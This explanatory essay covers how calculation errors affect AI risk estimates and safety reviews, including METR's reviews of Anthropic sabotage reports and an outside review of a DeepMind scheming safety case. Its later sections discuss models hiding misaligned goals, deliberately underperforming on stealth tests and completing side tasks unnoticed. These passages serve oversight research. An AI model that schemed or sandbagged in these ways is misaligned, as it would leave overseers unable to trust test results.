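People who rely on gut checks cannot know how many errors they miss. Some people thought a gut check was enough because an experienced manager would notice a large error and a small one would do little harm, which is partly right. But one analyst found a mistake worth several million dollars by "dumb, blind luck" on the night of the presentation to the board. A reference to a blank cell had removed a significant part of the analysis. The $110 million error that Powell and colleagues found in a company workbook had also passed whatever checks its users made.

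#### Informing decisions and making them

Caulkins and colleagues initially assumed that managers analyse their options in a spreadsheet and then choose largely on that basis. After the interviews, they concluded instead that spreadsheets "inform decisions but rarely make them". Many of the spreadsheets described a budget or past performance and contained no recommendation, and managers combined them with experience and other information. One financial executive called quantitative analysis "the first 75% of a decision". Other decisions emerged over months, so nobody could connect them to a particular figure.

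This helps to explain how most spreadsheets can contain errors without most decisions being bad. But it is less reassuring for some uses. The interviews included spreadsheets that produced bills automatically, so an error went straight to the customer. At one health insurer, a change in the units for prescription pills led a spreadsheet to approve reimbursements that were too high.

A release rule like the one proposed by Clymer and colleagues, which forbids release above a numerical threshold, is closer to automatic billing than to an executive weighing a budget. The verbal risk ratings that most AI companies use leave more room for judgement. But judgement can correct a bad number only if the decision-maker has another way of knowing roughly what it should be, as a manager who has seen ten annual budgets does. Nobody has comparable experience of catastrophes caused by AI, so a risk estimate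 that is ten times too low might look reasonable. Human judgement also doesn't always improve matters, as when the West Coast committee replaced a faulty calculation with an improper one.

At least eight people said that important spreadsheets sometimes received less review than ordinary ones, because senior executives did one-off analyses themselves, confidentiality limited who could see a file, or urgent decisions left no time for checking. All three conditions could apply to a risk estimate for an unreleased AI model. Developers have disclosed little about who checks these calculations internally, so it is unknown whether they usually do.

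Caulkins and colleagues found most participants through personal contacts, and 73% came from one region, so the sample does not represent organisations in general. They recruited this way partly because people are more willing to admit mistakes to someone a friend has recommended. Only one person they approached refused, and those who took part may have been unusually candid. The percentages show how many participants remembered each kind of error, not how often it happened.

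### What case collections leave out

The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group keeps a web page with scores of news stories about harmful spreadsheet errors. Caulkins and colleagues point out that, because so many organisations use spreadsheets, there could be scores of such stories even if the chance of harm to any one organisation were tiny. The stories show how errors get through, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

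Someone also has to find an error before it can enter a collection. JPMorgan examined its model closely after losing billions, and the transport department reexamined its own after the losing bidder sued. Herndon found the debt study's error because he was trying to reproduce the result and the authors sent him their file. If a risk model understates the chance of a rare event and the event doesn't happen, nobody may ever have a reason to check the model.

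Collections also leave out errors that someone caught in time and errors that made an organisation too cautious. If JPMorgan's formula had doubled the VaR, the traders would have complained, or the bank would have taken less risk and perhaps earned less, and neither outcome would have led to a Senate investigation.

### Errors in the convenient direction

People may question errors less when the results are convenient. At JPMorgan, the error lowered a risk estimate that traders wanted lower. In the West Coast case, both main faults made the required loans smaller, and larger loans would have been awkward for the department. An internal paper had warned that the model would require loans "unlikely to be deliverable by bidders" if revenue responded more strongly to GDP. The missing COVID-19 cases also made the epidemic look smaller than it was.

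The cases alone are weak evidence for this because errors that understate risk are more likely to end in a disaster and an inquiry. A collection of cases would therefore be full of such errors even if reviewers treated both directions alike. The errors were not all one-sided either. Two smaller inconsistencies in the West Coast model made the loans too large, and the debt study's formula dropped countries based on their place in the alphabet.

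The interviews provide somewhat better evidence, because they describe how people behave before anyone knows about an error. One person said, "Formulas are only examined in depth if there's a reason." An unwelcome result is more likely to give people a reason than a welcome one. Others described "wishful thinking", in which analysts tried different values for an uncertain input and chose the one that gave the conclusion they preferred, perhaps without realising it. Wishful thinking involves no formula errors, so asking the analysts to recheck their numbers would do little to correct it.

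Experiments outside spreadsheet research support the same conclusion. In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave students a test strip for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. Students who believed their result was bad news took longer to accept it and were more likely to repeat the test than those who believed the same result was good news. The experiment isolates the effect of wanting a particular answer, which the business cases cannot do, though its subjects were students worried about their health rather than professional reviewers.

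A moderate difference in scrutiny could bias a set of risk estimates even if the builders' mistakes were random and nobody intended to mislead. Suppose builders make ten errors that raise the estimates and ten that lower them, and reviewers find eight of the first kind but only four of the second. The overall detection rate is 60%, the same as the average in the experiments, but six of the eight remaining errors make the risk look too low.

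No published study appears to have measured this difference for spreadsheets. Researchers could easily test it by giving two groups of reviewers the same spreadsheet with planted errors and telling each group to hope for a different answer.

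## Published risk calculations for AI release decisions

Three published calculations show how a developer could quantify the risk of releasing an AI model. Clymer and colleagues published one in May 2025, Murray and colleagues published another that December, and Anterola, Ball and colleagues published the third in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). None comes from an AI company. All three multiply the number of attempts to cause harm by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage a successful attempt does, but they differ on which of these quantities AI changes.

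### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues model novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice makes an "attempt" by spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in one particular way. The uplift model compares the expected annual damage from these attempts with and without the AI assistant. According to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the model is meant to connect safeguard test results with release decisions.

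| Input | Meaning | Where the developer gets it |
|---|---|---|
| `a` | Attempts per year | Experts' estimates |
| `D` | Damage per successful attempt | Experts' estimates |
| `f(t)` | Share of novices who spend time t on an attempt | Experts' estimates |
| `p_none(t)` | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | Experts' estimates |
| `p_pre(t)` | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts, using tests of the assistant's abilities |
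| `Q` | Harmful requests a novice makes per day if there are no safeguards | Experts, using the same tests |
| `E(r)` | Extra time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards | Tests of the safeguards |

The developer first calculates the expected yearly damage without the assistant:

`R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt`

The integral is the average chance of success across all novices, given how long each keeps trying. For example, if half spend 30 days and have a 0.4% chance of success, and half spend 60 days and have a 1.6% chance, the average is 1%.

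The developer then needs the chance of success with the safeguarded assistant, `p_post`, and derives it from the curve for the assistant without safeguards:

`p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)`

In this equation, safeguards slow a novice down but change nothing else. Suppose a novice makes two requests a day and needs 60 answers, which would take 30 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another 20 days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 50 that they would otherwise have had on day 30. The delay reduces the risk because some novices give up before day 50.

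The last two steps are:

`R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt`

`Uplift = R(post) − R(none)`

Clymer and colleagues also simulate what would happen if someone published a way around all the safeguards. In their example, the estimated risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, because novices need time to use the method. They conclude that responding within one month would be fast enough. That conclusion depends on their example inputs, and they note that a month would be too slow if a novice could cause the harm within days.

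### What one wrong reference could do

Suppose experts expect 10 attempts a year, and each success would do $1 billion of damage. The average chance of success is 1% without the assistant, 5% with the assistant but no safeguards, and 1.5% with the safeguarded assistant. The expected damage is then $100 million, $500 million and $150 million a year, so the uplift from releasing the safeguarded assistant is $50 million a year.

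If a programmer typed `p_pre` instead of `p_none` in the formula for the risk without the assistant, this mechanical error would make the program subtract $500 million instead of $100 million and report an uplift of minus $350 million. The release would then be allowed under any positive threshold, even one of $10 million, although the true uplift is five times that amount.

The program would approve every other assistant too. In this model, safeguards can only slow novices down, so the risk with them is never higher than the risk without them, and the faulty uplift is never positive. The error can also make a more dangerous assistant look safer. If the chances of success were 20% without safeguards and 6% with them, the true uplift would rise to $500 million, while the faulty figure would fall to minus $1.4 billion.

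A negative uplift means that releasing the assistant prevents harm, which should make a reader suspicious, but the correct equations can also produce one. Taken literally, the equations imply that novices keep trying to get past the safeguards however long it takes. If the safeguards were perfect, `p_post` would be zero and the uplift would be minus $100 million. In reality, novices could ignore the assistant and work as they did before, so the true uplift would be about zero. A reader who had seen a few such results might no longer be surprised by a negative uplift. Minus $350 million is still impossible, because even perfect safeguards can't prevent more than the $100 million of damage expected without the assistant.

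A logic error could be harder to notice. `E(r)` is a range of delays rather than a single number, because some people get past safeguards much faster than others, and the equation does not specify how to average over them. Suppose every novice spends 60 days on an attempt, half of them lose no time to the safeguards, and the other half lose 100 days. A programmer who uses the average delay of 50 days leaves each novice 10 productive days. The model requires at least two weeks for any chance of success, so the calculated risk is zero. But half the novices have the full 60 days, and if their chance of success is 8%, the correct average across all novices is 4%. Zero is a believable result for good safeguards, so nobody would have an obvious reason to question it.

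The example safety case might not catch either error. It includes a claim that the uplift model estimates risk cautiously, supported by experts' assessments of the assumptions and inputs, but no claim that anyone has checked whether the program calculates the equations correctly.

### The assumptions behind the uplift model

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They write that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative:

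- Novices can succeed only if they spend at least two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- The assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards.
- Novices make a fixed number of requests per day and would gain little from more.

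The second assumption may matter most. The calculation uses the same `a` for the risk with the assistant and the risk without it, so it assumes that releasing the assistant leads no one new to try. If the release doubled the attempts in the example from 10 to 20, the expected damage with the assistant would be $300 million and the uplift would be $200 million, four times the original answer. A developer could account for the extra attempts by using a larger `a` for the risk with the assistant. Raising `a` in both places would only double the uplift, to $100 million.

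The third assumption fails if one novice succeeds and tells others how. The average number of successes might not change much in the first year, but several could happen together.

Forgetting that an assistant might attract new people is a formulation error. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge such limits, calling their work "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advising caution wherever a safety case depends on its details. They also warn against making every input as pessimistic as possible, because a developer would then keep "crying wolf" and restrict assistants that were safe enough.

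### Splitting the risk into smaller estimates

Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI use many narrow inputs in place of a few broad ones. They developed their method mainly for cyberattacks, where they can start from records of past incidents.

The researchers combine the standard lists of attackers, targets and methods into 560 possible scenarios, then choose nine that seem likely to account for much of the harm. For each scenario, they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimate these values for attacks made without AI, using past incidents where they can, and ask a cybersecurity expert to review the estimates.

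To estimate how AI changes each value, the researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They choose a task and ask experts, in effect, how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step with an AI model that could do this task but nothing harder. Repeating the question for about five increasingly difficult tasks produces a curve that relates benchmark scores to probabilities. When a new AI model comes out, a developer can use its score to read a probability off the curve.

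The experts answer separately, discuss their answers and then revise them. Each gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. According to Anterola and colleagues, human experts went through this process for only one of the nine scenarios. To extend the method, Murray and colleagues had an AI model play five different cybersecurity experts and averaged its answers. The trends and reasoning in those answers closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts.

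#### From the estimates to a total

Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random and uses only that expert's ranges, so an optimist's estimates are not mixed with a pessimist's. The results show how likely the expected yearly damage is to exceed a given amount.

If an attacker must complete every step, the program multiplies the steps' probabilities to get the chance that the attack succeeds. If any one of several routes is enough, it calculates the chance that at least one works. Suppose an attacker can get in by either of two routes, with chances of 30% and 40%, and must then complete another step with a chance of 50%. The chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%, so the attack has a 29% chance of success. A programmer who treated both routes as required steps would multiply all three numbers and get 6%, about a fifth of the correct figure. Anterola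 and colleagues warn about a similar mistake in models of biological attacks, where treating interchangeable routes as a single obstacle makes success look less likely than it is.

The researchers mention a standard correction for routes they didn't think of, but omitted it for simplicity. They also treat the number of attempts and the chance of success as unrelated once the computer has chosen an expert. Suppose two situations are equally likely, one with 100 attempts that each have a 10% chance of success and one with 20 attempts that each have a 2% chance. The expected number of successes is 5.2, but multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives 3.6, which is 31% too low.

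Murray and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their ranges describe uncertainty about averages rather than the full spread of outcomes. The ranges therefore probably underestimate risks where rare, extreme events cause most of the harm, which Murray and colleagues recommend modelling separately. This gap is serious for an AI developer mainly worried about catastrophes.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that the best AI models of the time raised the chance of a successful attack in seven of the nine scenarios. The exceptions were one kind of data theft by less capable attackers and espionage by the most capable ones.

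#### Three planted errors

Murray and colleagues also ran a small version of the experiments with seeded errors. They falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons given for those three, and asked a cybersecurity expert to review all 12. The expert disputed all three falsified probabilities.

This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three errors. A reviewer with the 60% detection rate measured in the spreadsheet experiments would find all three about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216). The test also covered only inputs. An expert who can recognise an implausible probability might not notice that a program multiplies it when it should add it, or that a scenario is missing.

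### Would it be better to ask experts directly?

SaferAI's researchers summarised their method in a LessWrong post, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. A commenter questioned whether the method needs so many steps. He suspected that experts would give better answers if someone described the AI model to them and simply asked how much damage to expect in a year.

His main reason was that a fixed chain of multiplications leaves out factors that could greatly change the result. If one type of attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals will try it. If losses grow, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene. Experts can account for these effects when they estimate the total, but not when they estimate the chance of completing one step.

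He was also unimpressed that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. If they agree on every input but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the inputs, and the chain merely hides that disagreement inside a structure the organisers chose.

The authors replied that their experts had found narrow questions easier. They added that a standard textbook cites three studies, published between 1988 and 1996, in which estimates built from parts were better than direct ones. They also thought experts asked about total damage might each imagine a different situation, so their answers would not be comparable. A chain also shows which steps contribute most to the risk, and so where better defences would help most.

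But they conceded much of the objection. They were not sure that the benefit of better inputs remains after the inputs are combined, and they said the fixed structure of their models was probably the biggest drawback. They would like to ask experts both kinds of question and use the direct estimates to correct the chain, but they have not had the time or money.

They defend imperfect numbers with an example from nuclear power. In 1975 a US government study called WASH-1400 made the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Regulators partly rejected its findings in 1979, but the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed most to the risk, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with such events. The commenter thought the comparison was weak because modelling helps much more in nuclear engineering, where the system is better understood, than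 in predicting what criminals will do.

Nobody appears to have tested the two approaches against each other on AI risk. The objection seems strongest for behaviour that responds to success, such as how often attackers try, and weakest for technical steps that researchers can test.

A direct estimate has no formulas to get wrong, but a reviewer can check little except the expert's explanation. Having both a direct estimate and a calculation would help expose large errors in the calculation. If experts thought a release would add tens of millions of dollars of damage and the program's answer was minus $350 million, somebody would probably look for the reason.

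### A dollar estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues chose expected harm per year as a common unit for comparing AI companies' thresholds. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026.

One published calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides this amount among ten types of attack and assumes that AI increases the number of attempts of each type by a certain percentage. For phishing, it assumes 80 million attempts a year and an AI increase of 20%, or 16 million. If 12% of the added attempts succeed and each costs the victim $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. Across all ten types, the added harm is $67.9 billion.

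Multiplying the published inputs reproduces the harm for each type and the total, so the arithmetic is correct. Anterola and colleagues then vary the starting estimate and the way the company releases the model. They compare the results with $1 billion, a figure they take from a California law.

| Who can use the model | Added harm if cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
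|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, who can also download and modify it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Any customer, through the company's servers | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Any customer, with extra filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The company's own staff only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

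At the central estimate, a company would have to block about 98.5% of the added harm to get below $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues chose the percentages for each kind of access without measuring them. With those percentages, vetting customers brings the added harm below $1 billion at every starting estimate in the table. They describe the results as targets for an audit rather than evidence that any company's vetting works.

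The comparison with $1 billion is also loose, because the law refers to damage from a single incident, whereas the table adds up damage from a year of mostly small crimes. An increase of $1 billion would be only 0.2% of the assumed yearly cost of cybercrime, which is too small to detect.

#### How much the other assumptions matter

Every figure in the table is proportional to the starting estimate, so varying that estimate tests only one input. The assumed increases in attempts, which have no source, affect the total just as much. The total for general release would fall below $1 billion only if these increases were about 68 times smaller, for example 0.3% more phishing instead of 20%. Increases that small seem unlikely for a highly capable model, so the conclusion that general release would add more than $1 billion of criminal harm is more reliable than the $67.9 billion figure.

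The choice of formula has a large effect on the estimated harm. Anterola and colleagues assume that new phishing attempts succeed 12% of the time, compared with 10% before AI, but they apply the higher rate only to the new attempts. Existing criminals can also use AI, and if their success rates rose to the same level in the six types of attack where the model assumes an improvement, the added harm would increase by $96.5 billion, to about $164 billion.

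The main estimate leaves out defenders' use of AI. Anterola and colleagues test its effect by removing up to 75% of the added harm from the most common attacks, which lowers the total to $30.7 billion. However, better defences would also stop some of the cybercrime that already happens. If AI prevented 14% of that, it would save $70 billion, and releasing the model would reduce harm overall, so the calculation doesn't establish whether the net effect is good or bad.

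The estimate also depends little on what the AI model can do. About 73% of the harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, and the calculation uses the same figures for these crimes when the model is weaker. It would therefore attribute $49.9 billion in added harm even to a model that could never complete a complex attack.

For two types of complex attack on large companies, Anterola and colleagues estimated a 60% chance of success because Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. When they instead multiplied estimates for the separate steps of such an attack, they got 8.4%. They note the sevenfold difference but do not resolve it. Using the lower figure would reduce the total to $52.4 billion, less than a quarter below the original. The effect is small only because common crimes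 make up most of the total, and the result of a risk model limited to complex attacks would change sevenfold.

#### A rule that does not do what it should

Anterola and colleagues suggest that a company should strengthen its safeguards once its model can complete the simulated attack at all, regardless of the dollar estimate. To meet their proposed threshold, the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate must be above zero, so one lucky run is not enough.

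This rule doesn't prevent one lucky run from triggering the threshold. It uses a Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. With one completion in ten attempts, for example, a 95% interval starts at about 0.25%.

This is a logic error, but it makes the rule more cautious, not less. Requiring the lower end to exceed, say, 2% would fix it. A model would then need at least two completions in ten attempts. The example shows that a careful group can publish such a mistake in a proposal meant to guide release decisions.

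### Numbers in developers' release documents

No AI company appears to have published a release decision based on an estimate of expected harm. Companies may make such estimates internally, but the frameworks and system cards (reports published with a new model) that Anterola and colleagues compared in mid-2026 relied on test results and written judgements.

Google DeepMind's thresholds come closest in wording to a risk calculation. They refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but the company gives no number for "severe". OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, for example whether it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met this description, but applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. That decision did not require an exact figure, and a moderate error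 in a test score would probably not have changed it.

Anthropic had trouble applying the wording of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, it wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower one. A model crosses the higher one if it can "significantly help" expert teams develop weapons far worse than those of the past. Anthropic acknowledged that many models already did so on a literal reading, but argued that this reading did not match the risks its policy was meant to address. It concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the higher threshold and said it would probably revise the text. A numerical threshold would have been harder to reinterpret, although the company could still have disputed the estimate behind it.

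The same kind of test result played different roles in OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified the model as high-risk for cyberattacks, added safeguards and set up a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the result triggered no requirement, though the company could still take precautions voluntarily.

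#### Thresholds for the pace of AI progress

The thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research do contain numbers. Anthropic's refers to a doubling of the normal rate of progress, provided that automation could plausibly explain much of it. OpenAI's refers to a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anterola and colleagues show that the two can be equivalent, since doubling the rate for a year and multiplying it by five for three months both give 12 extra months of progress.

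They propose the second version as a common minimum and apply it to Mythos Preview, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The model scored 161, compared with 145 for a model Anthropic had released 134 days earlier, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The earlier rate, calculated from two older Claude models, was 16.4 points a year, so progress had sped up by a factor of 2.7, well short of five.

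This calculation would fit in a few spreadsheet cells, but it is sensitive to choices that a reader might overlook. The earlier rate depends on only two models, and the researchers read the scores off a chart. Comparing Mythos Preview with the model released just before it gives a factor of 3.3 instead. The threshold matters more than either choice, because a rate of 2.7 is above Anthropic's doubling but below the proposed minimum. A company whose rate of progress tripled for two years would gain four extra years of progress without ever reaching the minimum.

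Test scores and rates of progress currently influence decisions more directly than any other numbers in these documents. An error in counting completed attacks or calculating a trend could change how a company classifies a model.

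## How AI safety cases and risk reports are reviewed

Anthropic's review process is the best documented. In 2025 the company sent its first risk report on sabotage to its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and to METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic (2025) included both reviews with the report and called the exercise a pilot of a "potential future accountability process". Both reviewers could read the passages the company had removed from the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first of several, and the later ones show in detail what outside reviewers check.

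### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

In February 2026, METR began reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's staff received the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. They rated each main claim on whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether they agreed with it.

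METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates 15 claims. METR found "significant issues" with the reasoning behind eight of them, meaning problems that made a claim notably less certain but did not overturn the report's main conclusion. It still agreed with nine of the claims and mostly agreed with five. It was uncertain only about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

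METR mainly judged an argument. For example, it asked whether the model had recognised that it was being tested and behaved better as a result. It also used its own measurements of the model's abilities, but it does not describe recalculating any of Anthropic's results.

The review contains some evidence that recalculation would have been worthwhile. One experiment tested whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that this experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments. Anthropic also disclosed that an automated scan of its training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them. Its staff had given those tasks a basic check by hand.

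#### A missing answer counted as a no

Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that the model could not automate AI research. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

Five of them had originally answered differently. Three had called it likely, and two had thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

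In its review of the sabotage report, METR objected that "0 of 16" overstated the result, but accepted that all five had changed their answers. METR then reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that used the same survey, and received more detail about the follow-up conversations. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) wrote in its summary that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. The correct result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one gave no answer.

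This is the closest any of these reviews came to checking a calculation. The mistake is like a spreadsheet formula treating a blank cell as zero, and METR noticed it only after seeing what the total was based on.

The survey's design mattered more than the miscount. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been a unanimous no. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommends adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

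Anthropic also followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no reason to think that anyone had put strong pressure on them, though it had received only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, this procedure can bias the result. If misreading the question led some employees to overstate the model's capabilities and others to understate them, following up only with the first group leaves the understatements uncorrected.

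#### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR wrote that, on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk from automated research was very low. But it agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR also wrote in its sabotage review that it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

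A company deciding whether to release a model does not yet have this kind of evidence. METR's agreement therefore supports the rating but not the process that produced it, which could still produce a wrong rating for the next model.

The reviews led to changes. After Anthropic revised the sabotage report, METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its list. METR published assessments of both the original and revised versions and recommended that readers use the original. The updated review of the automated research section no longer counts the survey result as an issue, because METR expected Anthropic to correct it, but an appendix still describes the mistake.

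The terms of the pilot limited METR's independence by letting Anthropic veto publication of either review, although METR could disclose that it was conducting one. Anthropic did not use the veto, and the only redaction was METR's rewording of one minor issue to reveal less about the model's training. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions. It has also started to work with more companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

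### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes what six reviewers found when they examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The reviewers had much less access than METR, which had a company's cooperation. They worked from public documents, though Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

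The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the company, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm this way, and tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases. It divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence, and the reviewer searches for "defeaters", which are reasons why a step might fail. A case succeeds only if no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and listed concerns. The team then made its own list of ways the model could cause harm, checked the logic of every step, and wrote three "counter-cases", which are arguments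 that the safety case was inadequate. They set out to show that the system was unsafe in order to offset a bias, since people who write safety cases tend to look for support.

#### What the reviewers found

Several problems came from the safety case's unclear scope and purpose. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The case applied to "internal deployment", but they could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or had written it purely as research.

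The reviewers also challenged the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. The company had reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from causing such harm. The reviewers found no worked examples or formal analysis to support this and offered two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million.

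The CrowdStrike example is the stronger of the two, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events were also accidents, whereas someone planning sabotage might need to hide their intentions beforehand. But they show that a single change that passes ordinary checks can do great damage before anyone can stop it.

#### Why the reviewers did not publish a number

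Two of the reviewers tried to measure how strongly the test results supported the claims. The usual measure is a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of a result if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a model without stealth abilities fails a test 90% of the time, while a model with them fails 30% of the time because the test is flawed or the model is hiding its abilities. A failure is then three times as likely if the model lacks stealth abilities.

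If a model fails five such tests and the tests are independent, the ratios multiply to 3^5, or 243, which is strong evidence. But if a stealthy model would fail all five for the same reason, such as deliberately underperforming, five failures are only slightly stronger evidence than one, and the ratio stays close to 3. Barrett and colleagues thought the company's stealth tests amounted to fewer independent tests than the company had run. They also considered the probabilities too subjective to publish, so they reported in words that the evidence gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked exceptional stealth on these particular tests, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack it in real use.

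The steps the reviewers list do not include rerunning Google DeepMind's tests, although the company had made them public. This review, too, examined the argument and left the test scores unchecked. That was probably the best use of the reviewers' time, because even a perfectly accurate score could not have fixed an undefined claim.

The review by Barrett and colleagues took about four person-months, spread over three months. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. A team working at the same pace as Barrett and colleagues would barely finish one round of comments before the next release. Full-time reviewers with access to the developer's staff and documents could work faster, because Barrett and colleagues spent some of their time reconstructing analyses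 that the company might already have had.

### Corrections the developers published

In October 2024, Anthropic also reported several ways it had fallen short of its safety policy in the policy's first year. It had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required, so the company used rough predictions instead. It judged that every lapse posed minimal risk. Anthropic (2026) keeps the list on its public page of policy changes.

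A more serious correction came in August 2026. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with the models and rate them. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging of suspicious messages, so the company got no alert.

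The February risk report did not cover these platforms. Spreadsheet researchers would call this an omission error. Correcting it raised Anthropic's rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". METR had not reviewed the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and it might not have found the error if it had, because a reader can't tell from a report that a platform is missing.

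To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had an AI model read every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read those 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This finding is less reassuring if the AI model missed many harmful conversations.

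#### A review written by Claude

Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos 5 to review the August report. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and took 24 minutes. It first disclosed its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It found the section it reviewed largely faithful to the evidence but made three criticisms: one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports", a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and the company had completely redacted an incident that the public should have learned about in some form. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without addressing them in full, citing a lack of time.

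An AI reviewer with this much access can check a report against far more internal evidence than METR received. But a company can't rely on the reviewer to find a problem that the company's own models share, and nobody has reported how many errors the reviewer missed.

People outside the company did not get the same opportunity. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, has been able to request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. It did not request one for the August report. The plans in Anthropic's policy for models that can automate research include review by at least one "disinterested external party", so outside review may become routine only once models are more capable.

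Some ratings in the same report depend little on calculation. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents, although it stated that its arguments probably still supported "very low". A reviewer could question that decision but could not check it by redoing a calculation. According to Claude's review, senior staff had disagreed about the change.

### Two mistakes in the underlying work

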